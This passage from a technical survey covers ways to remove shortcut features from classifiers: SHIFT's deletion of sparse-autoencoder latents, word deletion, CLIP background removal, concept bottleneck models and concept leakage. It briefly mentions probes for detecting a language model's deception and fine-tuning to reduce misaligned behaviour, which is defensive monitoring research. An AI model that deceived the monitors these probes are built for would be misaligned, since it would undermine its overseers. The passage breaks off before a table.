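Two later studies improved on SHIFT using the same dataset. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the general SAE with one specialised in rare concepts and reported better removal of gender information, partly because the new latents captured information that the general SAE had left in its reconstruction error. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used a faster method to select latents, and researchers then picked out those related to gender by hand. This method needed fewer latents and much less computing time than SHIFT, especially on large models.

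### SHIFT as a benchmark

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAEs called spurious correlation removal. They used more pairs of correlated labels, including some from Amazon reviews, and replaced the human reader with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

They used a single SAE at the layer the classifier reads, where a latent's influence is easy to calculate. If *dᵢ* is the latent's dictionary direction and *w* holds the classifier's weights, the influence is

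(dᵢ·w) × (average of zᵢ over positive examples − average of zᵢ over negative examples)

The judge read the most influential latents, and Karvonen and colleagues deleted those it considered unrelated to the intended label. The SAE's score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieved:

score = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained on the intended label − accuracy before)

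For example, the original SHIFT result without retraining would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86.

The judge was only moderately reliable. Karvonen and colleagues labelled 60 examples by hand and revised the judge's instructions where its labels differed from theirs. Afterwards, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. If half the latents were related to gender, a kappa of 0.44 would mean that the judge and the human labels agreed on 72% of them. Most of the judge's errors were missed relations.

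A faster version of the benchmark uses no judge and deletes the latents that most influence a probe trained to predict gender. Karvonen and colleagues consider it a good stand-in for the original, and scores with and without the judge correlated at 0.81. However, it requires labels for the shortcut. A high score then shows that an SAE separates the two concepts, but doesn't guarantee that a reader could find the right latents without those labels.

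In the benchmark's tests on Gemma 2 2B, two newer SAE designs, TopK and JumpReLU, clearly outperformed the standard design. But the benchmark compares SAEs with one another, so it can't show whether an SAE removes a shortcut better than a simpler method would.

### Deleting the words instead

A simpler method that needs no SAE worked about as well on the original task. The blog post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* describes training a probe on the same lopsided biographies with pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" deleted.

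The post also divides SHIFT's 55 deleted latents into two groups. Ten come from the SAE on the embeddings, which represent individual tokens before the network has processed any context. The other 45 come from later in the network.

| Method | Accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| SHIFT, all 55 latents | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding latents | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the 45 later latents | 84% | 58.5% |
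| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted, probe on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Most of SHIFT's benefit therefore came from latents that respond to particular words. On a different model, a probe on the embeddings alone reached 92.7% after the gendered words were removed, so telling professors from nurses requires little of a language model beyond its embeddings.

The comparison slightly favours word deletion, because its probe uses layer 1 while SHIFT's classifier uses layer 4. On layer 4, word deletion was only 86.5% accurate, well below SHIFT with retraining. If layer 1 was chosen using scores from the balanced test set, the choice relied on information that was not available to SHIFT.

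One reply to the post accepted its main criticism. According to the reply, the original experiment showed that deleting latents can remove a concept so completely that a classifier can't relearn it, but not that this works better than simpler methods, and SHIFT might fail wherever word deletion fails. It also noted that SHIFT has one advantage, because reading the latents can expose a correlation nobody had noticed, whereas word deletion requires knowing what to delete. Marks wrote that the result made him less confident that SHIFT would work on more complicated correlations but left his conceptual argument intact.

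A better test would involve a shortcut that isn't visible in individual words. The post suggests using SHIFT to improve a deception probe in the setting of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, and says that success there would conclusively prove that SHIFT is useful. Yoo and Skapars took their datasets from the same source, so their experiment is close to this proposal. But they kept principal components rather than deleting latents, so their result supports selecting directions by meaning more than it supports SAEs.

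### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) deleted concepts while fine-tuning the language model itself, a method they call concept ablation fine-tuning. According to Yoo and Skapars, the method uses automatic descriptions to identify the concepts and deletes them to reduce misaligned behaviour.

Deleting a concept during fine-tuning can affect what a network learns. The network continues its computation from activations h′ that have no component along the concept's direction *s*. Suppose the next step multiplies h′ by a matrix *W*. On each example, the gradient for *W* is *g*(h′)ᵀ, where *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to that step's output. Multiplying this gradient by *s* gives *g*(h′·s) = 0. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes how *W* responds to *s*, however well the concept predicts the training target. This holds only for *s*,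 so if the network also represents the concept elsewhere, training can still use it.

SHIFT with retraining applies the logic of concept ablation fine-tuning on a smaller scale, since the classifier learns from activations without the deleted latents. Unlike a restricted probe, concept ablation fine-tuning changes the language model. The post on word deletion describes the results of Casademunt and colleagues as promising and their datasets as more complex than Bias in Bios, but calls the settings fairly artificial.

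### Removing backgrounds from image embeddings

A shortcut is harder to delete from an image than a pronoun is from a text. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) removes backgrounds from CLIP's internal representation instead of from the images. CLIP is a model that represents images and captions as vectors, called embeddings, in the same space. It can classify a picture without further training by comparing the picture's vector with those of "a landbird" and "a waterbird" and choosing the closer one.

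Zhao and colleagues approximated each image's embedding as a combination of 50 directions at right angles to one another:

h ≈ Σ αⱼcⱼ

They found these directions by rotating the main directions of variation so that each image has a few large strengths αⱼ and many small ones. This makes the directions easier to interpret. In their examples, an unrotated direction mixes furniture with animals, while a rotated one shows butterflies feeding on flowers.

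To find the background directions, they wrote captions that combined different birds with different backgrounds. They treated a direction as a background direction, and set its strength to zero, if the captions closest to it shared a background but named different birds. This method requires no labelled images, but someone has to suspect the background first.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% to 60.7%, and average accuracy rose from 84.8% to 89.6%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 directions raised worst-group accuracy only to 39.0%, so the deletion accounts for nearly all of the gain. On CelebA, with eyeglasses as the shortcut, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.2% to 75.1%, but rebuilding alone raised it to 74.9%. On wildlife photographs of 182 species, with camera location as the shortcut, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 18.8%.

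CLIP had not been trained on the Waterbirds images, so its reliance on backgrounds came from its own training data. The experiment therefore shows that a person can identify and remove a background by its meaning, but it doesn't compare a restricted probe with a dense one fitted to the same examples. The final accuracy is also modest. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% on the worst group by retraining on balanced images, although they used a different network and background labels.

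### Cleaning the data after reading the latents

Deleting gendered words changes the training data but doesn't restrict which directions the probe can use. Interpreting latents can also guide this kind of cleaning, because if a latent for a spurious feature separates the classes, the dataset has a flaw.

Smith and colleagues found the question mark shortcut in their harmful-intent data this way, along with other formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets. They doubt they would have noticed the question marks if they had used only linear probes and not read the data by hand.

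Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found the full stops at the end of machine-written texts when a latent that responded to punctuation led them to check the last token of every text.

They then tested whether a dense probe would have revealed the same flaw. They applied their logistic regression probe to 2.8 million tokens of general text and listed the tokens with the highest average scores. At least six of the top ten contained a full stop, so finding this shortcut didn't require an SAE. Smith and colleagues think a similar check might have worked on their own data.

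Latents still have some advantages for this purpose. Published SAEs often come with descriptions of their latents, which are easy to look up. A dictionary can also list shortcuts separately, whereas a dense probe produces a single ranking of tokens that may mix several of them.

Some of the flaws Kantamneni and colleagues found involve text length. In three tasks about news articles, a latent described as relating to mathematical and programming notation separated the classes with an AUROC of about 0.99. The same latent perfectly separated short from long texts in a fourth task, which suggests that the articles in different classes also differed in length.

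Inspection can expose wrong labels as well as shortcuts. In CoLA, an established dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, one latent that responds to ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels. For instance, it responded to "An example of these substances be tobacco", which CoLA labels as grammatical. The dense probe flagged the same sentence. Kantamneni and colleagues used three language models to classify 1,000 sentences, and the majority verdict differed from 25% of the labels. The original check with native speakers had found 13% disagreement, so the models may have been too strict.

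On the sentences where the vote contradicted the label, the single latent was more accurate than a probe with 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than the dense probe. A single latent has little capacity to imitate mistakes in the labels. But all three were about equally accurate on the full set of corrected labels, so the single latent must have done worse on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly.

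A flaw in a dataset is there whichever model is being monitored, so Smith and colleagues suggest inspecting the dataset with an open model that already has SAEs, such as Gemma 2, before training a probe on a larger model that has none. The probe on the larger model can then be dense, so the larger model doesn't need an SAE.

Some shortcuts are too closely tied to the property to edit out of the text. For example, deleting the instruction to be honest or deceptive from the lie detection data of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues would also remove the model's reason to lie. The remaining option is to add examples in which the shortcut leads to the wrong answer, as von Klinski and colleagues did.

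## Concept bottleneck models when the background changes

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) uses concepts that someone has named in advance, whereas choosing latents or principal components by meaning involves interpreting features that a network has already learned. The idea that CBMs protect against shortcuts goes back to a 2020 experiment with birds on new backgrounds, but later results on Waterbirds have been much less favourable.

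### Training a concept bottleneck

Koh and colleagues turn an ordinary image network into a CBM by resizing one layer so that it has one entry per concept. The layers up to that one form *g*, which predicts the concepts *c* of an image *x*, and the rest form *f*, which predicts the label *y*. Let L_C be the loss on the concepts, added up over all of them, and L_Y the loss on the label. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of training the two parts:

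- Independent training fits *g* to the concept labels and *f* to the true concepts. Only at test time does *f* receive predicted concepts.
- Sequential training fits *g* first and then fits *f* to the predictions of *g*, so that *f* can give less weight to concepts that *g* predicts badly.
- Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising the sum below over the training images.

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)

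A very large λ makes joint training equivalent to sequential training. When λ is near zero, the concept labels no longer affect training and the result is an ordinary network. At values in between, the label loss can change the concept scores to make them more useful for predicting the label.

A post-hoc CBM, which is a sparse linear probe on concept scores from a frozen network, needs far fewer concept annotations than the original kind of CBM. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the original kind needed about 20 times as many to reach similar accuracy on the task with 200 bird species.

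The restriction can lower accuracy, though. With eight dermatological concepts, a post-hoc CBM distinguished malignant from benign skin lesions with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the unrestricted network. On a second set of lesion images, which the network had not been trained on, the post-hoc CBM scored 0.736 and a dense linear probe scored 0.821.

### TravelingBirds

Koh and colleagues built the TravelingBirds dataset to test CBMs when the background shifts. They cut the birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto scenes from a database of places. In the training set, each of the 200 species had its own randomly chosen kind of place, so all the robins might appear against the sky. In the test set, they shuffled the pairings, so the robins might all be on grassy plains. This shift is harsher than the one in Waterbirds, where the background still matches the bird in half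 the test images.

| Model | Error on ordinary photographs | Error on TravelingBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 62.7% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% |

The CBMs were less accurate than the standard network on ordinary photographs but 13 to 15 percentage points more accurate on TravelingBirds. They still misclassified about half the birds there, and their average concept error was about 7%, roughly double that on ordinary photographs.

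Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that many species share each concept. Suppose the species are equally common and 40 of them have black wings. In the training set, each species has a correlation of 1 with its own background, but black wings have a correlation of only about 0.14 with the background of any one of those 40 species. The 40 backgrounds together still identify black wings perfectly, because every bird of a species has the same concept labels. But the network would have to learn 40 kinds of scene to exploit this, whereas wing colour is a single visible pattern.

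A concept bottleneck can protect against a background shortcut only if each concept is less closely tied to the shortcut than the label is, and the concepts together still identify the label. A concept that only one species has would not protect the model, because it would match that species' background exactly. Koh and colleagues also say they would not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

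The condition is harder to meet with only two classes. In the Waterbirds training set, the correlation between bird type and background is about 0.87. If a concept is related to the background only through bird type, its correlation with the background grows with its correlation with bird type. For example, a concept that has a correlation of 0.7 with bird type has a correlation of about 0.6 with the background.

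The experiment also lacks a control for the extra labels used to train the CBMs. These labels covered 112 bird attributes, and the ordinary network never received them. Koh and colleagues also trained a network that predicted the attributes as a side task, without a bottleneck, and its error on ordinary photographs was only 16.2%. They give no TravelingBirds result for this network, so the gain there could come from the extra labels, the bottleneck or both. The ordinary network and the CBMs also learned different activations, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of restricting a probe on fixed activations.

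### Coloured backgrounds

In a similar test, the gain was much smaller. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, put birds on plain coloured backgrounds. Each species had a random colour, which appeared behind it in 80% of the training images and 30% of the shifted test images. In a second test, on CelebA, the models had to predict gender, and blonde hair was a shortcut to the answer "female". These are the accuracies:

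| Model | Birds, familiar | Birds, shifted | CelebA, familiar | CelebA, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 86.9% | 27.7% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| Independent CBM | 81.1% | 30.9% | 93.8% | 76.2% |
| Sequential CBM | 81.2% | 30.8% | 93.8% | 76.1% |
| Joint CBM | 83.6% | 32.9% | 94.7% | 80.1% |
| Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou's CBM | 85.8% | 36.2% | 95.9% | 82.0% |

During training, the last model also predicts the label directly from the image as a side task, and an extra loss pushes apart the representations of images with different concepts. Its final prediction still depends only on the concept scores.

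On the shifted bird images, the independent and sequential CBMs gained about three points in accuracy, but each accuracy is uncertain by two to three points. They gained nothing on CelebA, which fits the argument about sharing because that task has only two classes. However, the argument doesn't explain why the joint CBM gained about four points on CelebA.

Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also tested the models on bird images with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions. The ordinary network averaged 63.3%, and the three kinds of CBM from Koh and colleagues averaged between 61.8% and 63.4%. A bottleneck therefore doesn't seem to help with changes unrelated to a shortcut.

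### Results on Waterbirds and Pawrious

Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, compared CBMs with other methods on Waterbirds and on a dataset of generated dog pictures called Pawrious. In the Pawrious training set, 90% of the companion dogs are on snow and 90% of the working dogs are in a jungle. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

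| Method | Waterbirds | Pawrious |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 60.0% | 75.6% |
| Label-Free CBM | 54.6% | 46.7% |
| Post-hoc CBM | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| SALF-CBM | 65.1% | Not tested |
| SEG-MIL-CBM | 72.0% | 87.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.0% | 86.7% |
| DFR | 92.9% | Not tested |

Label-Free and post-hoc CBMs give each concept one score for the whole image. Both methods did worse than the ordinary classifier on both datasets, and on Pawrious the post-hoc CBM classified fewer than one in five images correctly in its worst group. Eisenberg and colleagues suggest that whole-image scores preserve information about the background, which here predicts the label very well.

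SALF-CBM and SEG-MIL-CBM also use the location of a concept in the image. SEG-MIL-CBM, the method Eisenberg and colleagues propose, uses existing vision models to find concepts in the image and cut out the regions where they appear. It then scores the concepts in each region separately and combines the regions:

class score = Σ αᵢgᵢ

Here *gᵢ* is the evidence for the class from the concepts in region *i*, and αᵢ is the weight the model learns for that region. If the bird and the water are in different regions, the model can give the water little weight. This won't work if the segmentation misses the bird or puts it in the same region as the background.

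The gain on Waterbirds seems to depend little on what the concepts mean. In a follow-up test with a different image network, the full method reached 71.3% accuracy on the worst group. It reached 72.0% when Eisenberg and colleagues removed the loss that ties the scores to named concepts, and still reached 68.7% with a single region covering the whole image. Keeping only the regions with the bird helped more, raising worst-group accuracy on 1,000 test images from 70.5% to 78.1%, so the learned weights had not fully excluded the background.

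DFR, which retrains the last layer on balanced data, remains about 20 points ahead of the best CBM on Waterbirds. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports similar figures, 92.3% for DFR and 91.6% for Group DRO. Both methods use background labels, while SEG-MIL-CBM trains without them. Some of these numbers also come from different papers and networks, so small differences mean little, but a 20-point gap is large.

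### Deleting a concept

One practical advantage of a CBM over a dense probe is that a person who sees "water" among its concepts can delete it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on MetaShift, a collection of everyday photographs sorted by what else is in the picture. In one of the ten scenarios, every training image of a table also contained a dog, but no test image of a table did. They set the weight of "dog" in the score for "table" to zero.

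Average accuracy over the ten scenarios rose from 65.6% to only 68.6%. Deleting a concept with a large weight lowers the class's score on many images, so the class loses to its competitors even when the other concepts point to it. Yuksekgonul and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each remaining positive weight by

1 + (sum of deleted weights) / (sum of remaining positive weights)

If "dog" had a weight of 3 and two useful concepts had weights of 1 each, the factor would be 1 + 3/2 = 2.5, and the total would stay at 5. This correction raised accuracy to 75.0%, compared with 85.9% from training on images from the shifted distribution.

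The hybrid version, which adds a second classifier on the full activations, had a smaller gain in accuracy, from 65.7% to 71.3%. The gain was probably smaller because the second classifier still had access to the shortcut.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues then tested whether people could find the shortcut without being told what it was. They showed 30 volunteers, mostly machine learning researchers and practitioners, the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class in each of nine scenarios. The volunteers deleted 3.65 concepts on average and took about 34 seconds per scenario.

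| Method | Accuracy on the affected class |
|---|---|
| No deletion | 62.0% |
| Same number of concepts deleted at random | 60.4% |
| Concepts deleted by volunteers | 71.9% |
| Concepts deleted using test labels | 74.0% |
| Training on the shifted data | 82.4% |

All 30 volunteers improved the average accuracy. The random deletions are the control that Yoo and Skapars' experiment with principal components lacked, and they show that the choice of concepts mattered. But the volunteers chose from a short list, and each scenario had a fairly obvious shortcut, such as a cat in every picture of a keyboard.

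### When deletion makes things worse

Later studies show that deletion on its own can do serious damage. Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, compared a sparse linear CBM with one that adds up a curve for each concept:

score = Σ fⱼ(zⱼ)

Here *zⱼ* is the score of concept *j*. The curves *fⱼ* are obtained from boosted decision trees using the Hoeffding decomposition. Both CBMs used about ten concepts per class.

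In one MetaShift scenario, most training images of beds included cats, while the test images included dogs. When Bénard and colleagues deleted the concept "cat" without retraining, the linear CBM's accuracy on beds fell from 78% to zero, while the Hoeffding CBM's fell only from 87% to 82%. Across six such scenarios, deletion reduced average accuracy over all classes from 85.0% to 78.1% for the linear CBM and from 84.8% to 83.1% for the Hoeffding CBM.

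Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear CBM had relied entirely on the shortcut. But before the "cat" concept was deleted, the model had recognised 78% of the beds in test images with dogs instead of cats. The deletion may instead have lowered the bed score on every image, with or without a cat. CLIP's concept scores typically vary between 0.1 and 0.3, so they stay positive even when the concept is absent. If "cat" has a weight of 20 and scores 0.25 with a cat and 0.15 without one, it adds 5 to the bed score when a cat is present and 3 when it is not. Without that contribution, "bed" may never get the highest score. In that case the remaining concepts might still identify beds, and rescaling the weights or refitting the offset could restore much of the accuracy.

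The Hoeffding CBM shows a similar imbalance on Waterbirds. When Bénard and colleagues deleted its background concepts, the model predicted "landbird" far too often. Accuracy on landbirds on water rose from 58.0% to 97.7%, but accuracy on waterbirds on water fell from 89.3% to 36.1%.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, had six computer science graduate students mark unwanted concepts in two kinds of CBM. One was a post-hoc CBM built on CLIP, which used about 10 to 30 concepts. The other was PIP-Net, which learns 100 to 200 typical image patches and uses them as concepts. GPT-3.5 Turbo also marked concepts in the post-hoc CBM. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

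| Step | Post-hoc CBM, students | Post-hoc CBM, GPT-3.5 | PIP-Net, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 25.8% | 71.9% |
| Concepts deleted | 13.9% | 2.5% | 74.4% |
| Deleted, then retrained | 33.2% | 38.0% | 72.5% |
| Deleted, then retrained with new weights on the images | 55.6% | 61.9% | 74.2% |
| The same, with altered images as well | 51.9% | 58.3% | 79.4% |

The post-hoc CBM starts so low partly because Enouen and Galhotra deliberately included background concepts such as "beach" and "forest" in its concept list. Deletion made it worse, while PIP-Net improved slightly. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that deletion harmed the post-hoc CBM more because it used so few concepts and had relied on the shortcut instead of useful ones.

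Two students marking the same post-hoc CBM agreed on 51.4% of its Waterbirds concepts, compared with 97.9% for PIP-Net. This may be one reason the post-hoc CBM's results varied so widely, with standard deviations of about 15 points after deletion and after reweighting.

### Why retraining matters

A sparse classifier gives most concepts a weight of zero. If "lake" and "forest" already separate most of the training images, "orange eyes" may get no weight, even if it would help on new backgrounds. Deleting the background concepts leaves that weight at zero, and only retraining can change it.

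Bénard and colleagues also retrained their CBMs on the bird concepts alone, using the same training images. Accuracy on waterbirds on land, the worst group, rose from 22.1% before any deletion to 35.2% for the linear CBM, and from 34.9% to 41.3% for the Hoeffding CBM. Both models still misclassified most waterbirds on land, probably because the scores for the bird concepts still depended on the background, even with no background concepts left.

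Retraining on the same lopsided data can also bring the shortcut back. In Enouen and Galhotra's experiment, the retrained post-hoc CBM gave large weights to "water" and "bamboo", which had not been among its main concepts before. The students had seen only the concepts the classifier was then using, a small fraction of the several hundred on its list, so the classifier could still use other background concepts. In the SHIFT experiment on professions, by contrast, retraining on lopsided data worked well because the deletion had removed enough of the gender information.

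Enouen and Galhotra's solution is to use the deleted concepts to correct the training data. They first compute each training image's scores for the deleted concepts, which serve as rough background labels. They pair these scores with the image's true class, then make a second set of pairs in which they shuffle the classes. In the shuffled set, the background and the class are unrelated. A small classifier learns to tell the two sets apart, and if η is the probability it gives that an image's pair comes from the shuffled set, the image's weight in retraining is

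weight = η / (1 − η)

A waterbird with a low score for "lake" is rare in the real data but more common after shuffling, so it gets a large weight. With perfect background labels, the ideal weight for each group would be

P(class) × P / P(class and background)

The table compares these ideal weights with the average weights Enouen and Galhotra obtained from one student's choices:

| Group | Training images | Weight from concept scores | Ideal weight |
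|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The estimated weights are too small for the rare groups and too large for the common ones. Before reweighting, 5% of the waterbirds and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The estimated weights change these shares to about 39% and 88%, while the ideal weights would make both 74%. The background therefore still predicts the bird type after reweighting, but much less reliably.

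Enouen and Galhotra also alter some of the low-weight images, for example by blending a picture of bamboo into a photograph of a waterbird on water. This helped PIP-Net but not the post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds, although the post-hoc results vary too much to be conclusive.

On a cat-versus-dog version of MetaShift, the post-hoc CBM already had a worst-group accuracy of 84.5%. Deletion by the students lowered this to 73.9%, ordinary retraining brought it back to 84.4%, and the full method raised it to 89.3%. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* lists 72.8% for DFR on MetaShift. PIP-Net reached only 57.3% with the same images and full method, so the result depends heavily on the choice of network, and the CBM's higher score doesn't show that it is better than DFR.

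### The cost in labels

The original CBMs need concept labels for their training data. The bird photographs came with attribute labels, but these were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the majority label for each attribute. A post-hoc CBM can work from the concepts' names alone if CLIP represents them well, but CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts, such as a blue-white veil over a skin lesion.

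Deleting concepts and reweighting the images requires a judgement about each concept the classifier uses, but no background labels for individual images. DFR needs a background label for every held-out image, which means 1,199 labels on Waterbirds. When the shortcut is known and easy to see, this labelling is a modest amount of work for a much higher worst-group accuracy. Deletion is more attractive when nobody has identified the shortcut yet, or when labelling it would require an expert.

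The weights depend only on the class labels and the scores for the unwanted concepts, so the final classifier doesn't have to be a CBM to benefit from the reweighting. A dense probe could be trained on the full activations with the same weights. Enouen and Galhotra's comparison doesn't include such a probe, so it doesn't show whether restricting the classifier to concepts adds anything once the data has been reweighted.

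## How shortcuts pass through a concept layer

A classifier restricted to bird concepts, like the retrained models of Bénard and colleagues, can still rely on the background. The detector for a concept such as wing colour may have learned the shortcut, so its score is wrong on new backgrounds. Or the score may be right about the wings but also carry information about the background, which researchers call leakage.

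### Concept detectors that learn the shortcut

In *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of concept model to tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. The concepts were the digit's number and its colour. Every odd digit was green in the training images, but every even digit was green in the test images. In their own model, a causal graph determined which concepts could affect the answer. A search algorithm linked colour to oddness because they occurred together in training, and a language model then removed the link.

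This model still failed on the test images, as did all the others. De Felice and colleagues then replaced the predicted concepts with their true values, one at a time. Supplying the true colour made no difference to any model, presumably because the models already recognised colours correctly. Supplying the true number raised their own model's accuracy to about 90%, the largest improvement of any model.

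Most of that model's errors therefore seem to have come from the number detector, probably because colour was also a clue to the number. A green training digit could be only one of five numbers, and cutting the link between colour and the answer did not change that.

Detectors can also read a concept from the wrong part of an image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of bird photographs and measured how much the concept scores changed. A concept's score changed by 0.113 on average when they covered the part it describes, and by 0.107 when they covered a part that belongs to another concept. In one example, the model still gave the tail's colour with the tail hidden. Raman and colleagues attribute this to the model inferring the colour from the body or head. On photographs of everyday objects, the two changes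 were 0.144 and 0.095.

The bird labels may encourage this, because all birds of a species share the same concept labels. Anything that identifies the species therefore also identifies the labelled tail colour. A detector that uses no information from the tail can still get a perfect training score, but it will fail when tail and body colours occur in new combinations.

Raman and colleagues also made images of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position gave no information about the others, so there was no shortcut to learn. The networks recognised every shape correctly. In the worst case, though, deliberately chosen changes elsewhere in the image could shift a concept's score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. When the researchers covered the relevant shape, a seven-layer network's scores changed by 0.500, compared with 0.052 when they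 covered other shapes, so the network normally relied on the right part of the image. Training on more combinations of concepts made the scores steadier across ordinary images, including real photographs.

Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, distinguish three ways a concept model can fail on new data:

- **Unstable detectors:** noise or blur changes the concept scores, although the concepts in the image are the same.
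- **Shifted use of concepts:** the concepts themselves change, for example from water to land, and the label predictor still relies on the old pattern.
- **Incomplete concept set:** the concepts leave out something essential, so no label predictor that uses only them can work on both distributions.

A better detector would fix only the first problem.

Choi and colleagues' remedy uses unlabelled images from the new distribution to adjust the concept directions and the label predictor, and to add new directions. It raised accuracy by up to 28%. A dense probe could also adapt to unlabelled images, so this gain doesn't by itself show that a concept-based probe works better.

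### Leakage

Suppose a detector gives these scores for "black wings":

| Wings | Over water | Over land |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Another colour | 0.2 | 0.1 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the detector is always right. But the exact score also reveals the background, since scores of 0.9 and 0.2 occur only when the background is water.

A linear label predictor can't extract the background from this score alone, because the values for land and water alternate. It can with a second concept. Suppose black tails always go with black wings, and the tail score is 0.85 or 0.15 whatever the background. Then

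20 × (wing score − tail score)

is 1 over water and −1 over land. Someone reading the model would see two sensible concepts, both detected correctly, while the label predictor uses them to detect water.

Now let the task be to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with both types equally common and equally likely to have black wings. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. The true concepts say nothing about the type of bird, so the best possible accuracy from them is 50%, but the leaky model gets 95%. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as this surplus:

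leakage = max(accuracy of the model − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

Here the leakage is 45 percentage points. If the background matches the bird only half the time in new data, the model's accuracy falls to 50% and the measured leakage falls to zero, although the model still classifies birds by background. Leakage therefore has to be measured on data where the shortcut holds.

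Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure leakage using information instead of accuracy. They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the predicted scores together. Leakage is how much adding the scores reduces uncertainty about the label. In the bird example it is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. The estimates followed the expected trend on synthetic data, but some on small datasets were negative, although the true value cannot be.

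Neither measure can detect leakage when the true concepts already determine the label, because the concept scores cannot then add information about it. In the standard version of the task with 200 bird species, each species has its own combination of concepts, so neither measure would detect leakage even if a model relied on the background. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes definitions that consider one concept at a time and test whether its score carries more information about the label, or about another concept, than its true value does. These definitions can register leakage even when the full set of concepts determines the label.

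Leakage and inaccurate concept scores can occur separately. Schmalwasser and colleagues fitted concept scores to the task's own images and found that a freely trained label predictor still used leaked information. With a theoretically optimal label predictor, they measured no leakage, even when the concept scores were inaccurate because they had been fitted to images from another distribution.

### Early demonstrations

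Leakage became a recognised problem within about two years of Koh and colleagues' paper. Espinosa Zarlenga credits Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) with showing that label predictors can exploit extra information in real-valued scores. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues found considerable leakage under joint training, even with uncorrelated concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021) used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score, and found that concept scores also depended on irrelevant parts of the image. Havasi and colleagues (2022) studied leakage when the concepts don't fully determine the label, and proposed two remedies, binary scores and a side channel, that later work builds on.

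Joint training makes leakage easier because the label loss can change the scores. In the bird example, the label predictor needs large weights to exploit a gap of 0.1 between water and land, and a penalty on the weights discourages this. Joint training can widen the gap. If the gap doubles, half the weight is enough, and the squared penalty falls to a quarter. Independent training gives the label predictor only true concept values, where the wings and tail always agree, so training doesn't push it to use the difference between their scores.

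### Remedies and their cost

Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.8, but some information can still leak through the detector's mistakes. For example, if a detector sometimes misses black wings over land but never over water, a black tail with supposedly pale wings indicates land.

Makonnen and colleagues report that Mahinpei and colleagues found less leakage with binary scores than with real-valued ones. Sinha and Zhang describe the same finding the other way round in their survey. The first account is more plausible because rounding a given set of scores can't add information.

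Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add an explicit penalty on extra information. Ordinary training requires a score to contain its concept but doesn't stop it from containing anything else. For a yes-or-no concept, their penalty is proportional to

(score − target)²

where the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This pulls all black-winged birds towards the same score, whatever the background. They also add random noise to the scores during training, which tends to hide any small differences that remain.

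If the penalty works perfectly, the model can't be more accurate than the best predictor from the true concepts. The same limit applies to any method that removes all leakage, and it can be costly. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, compared models with and without a side channel, an extra route by which information from the image reaches the label predictor. These are accuracies on familiar data:

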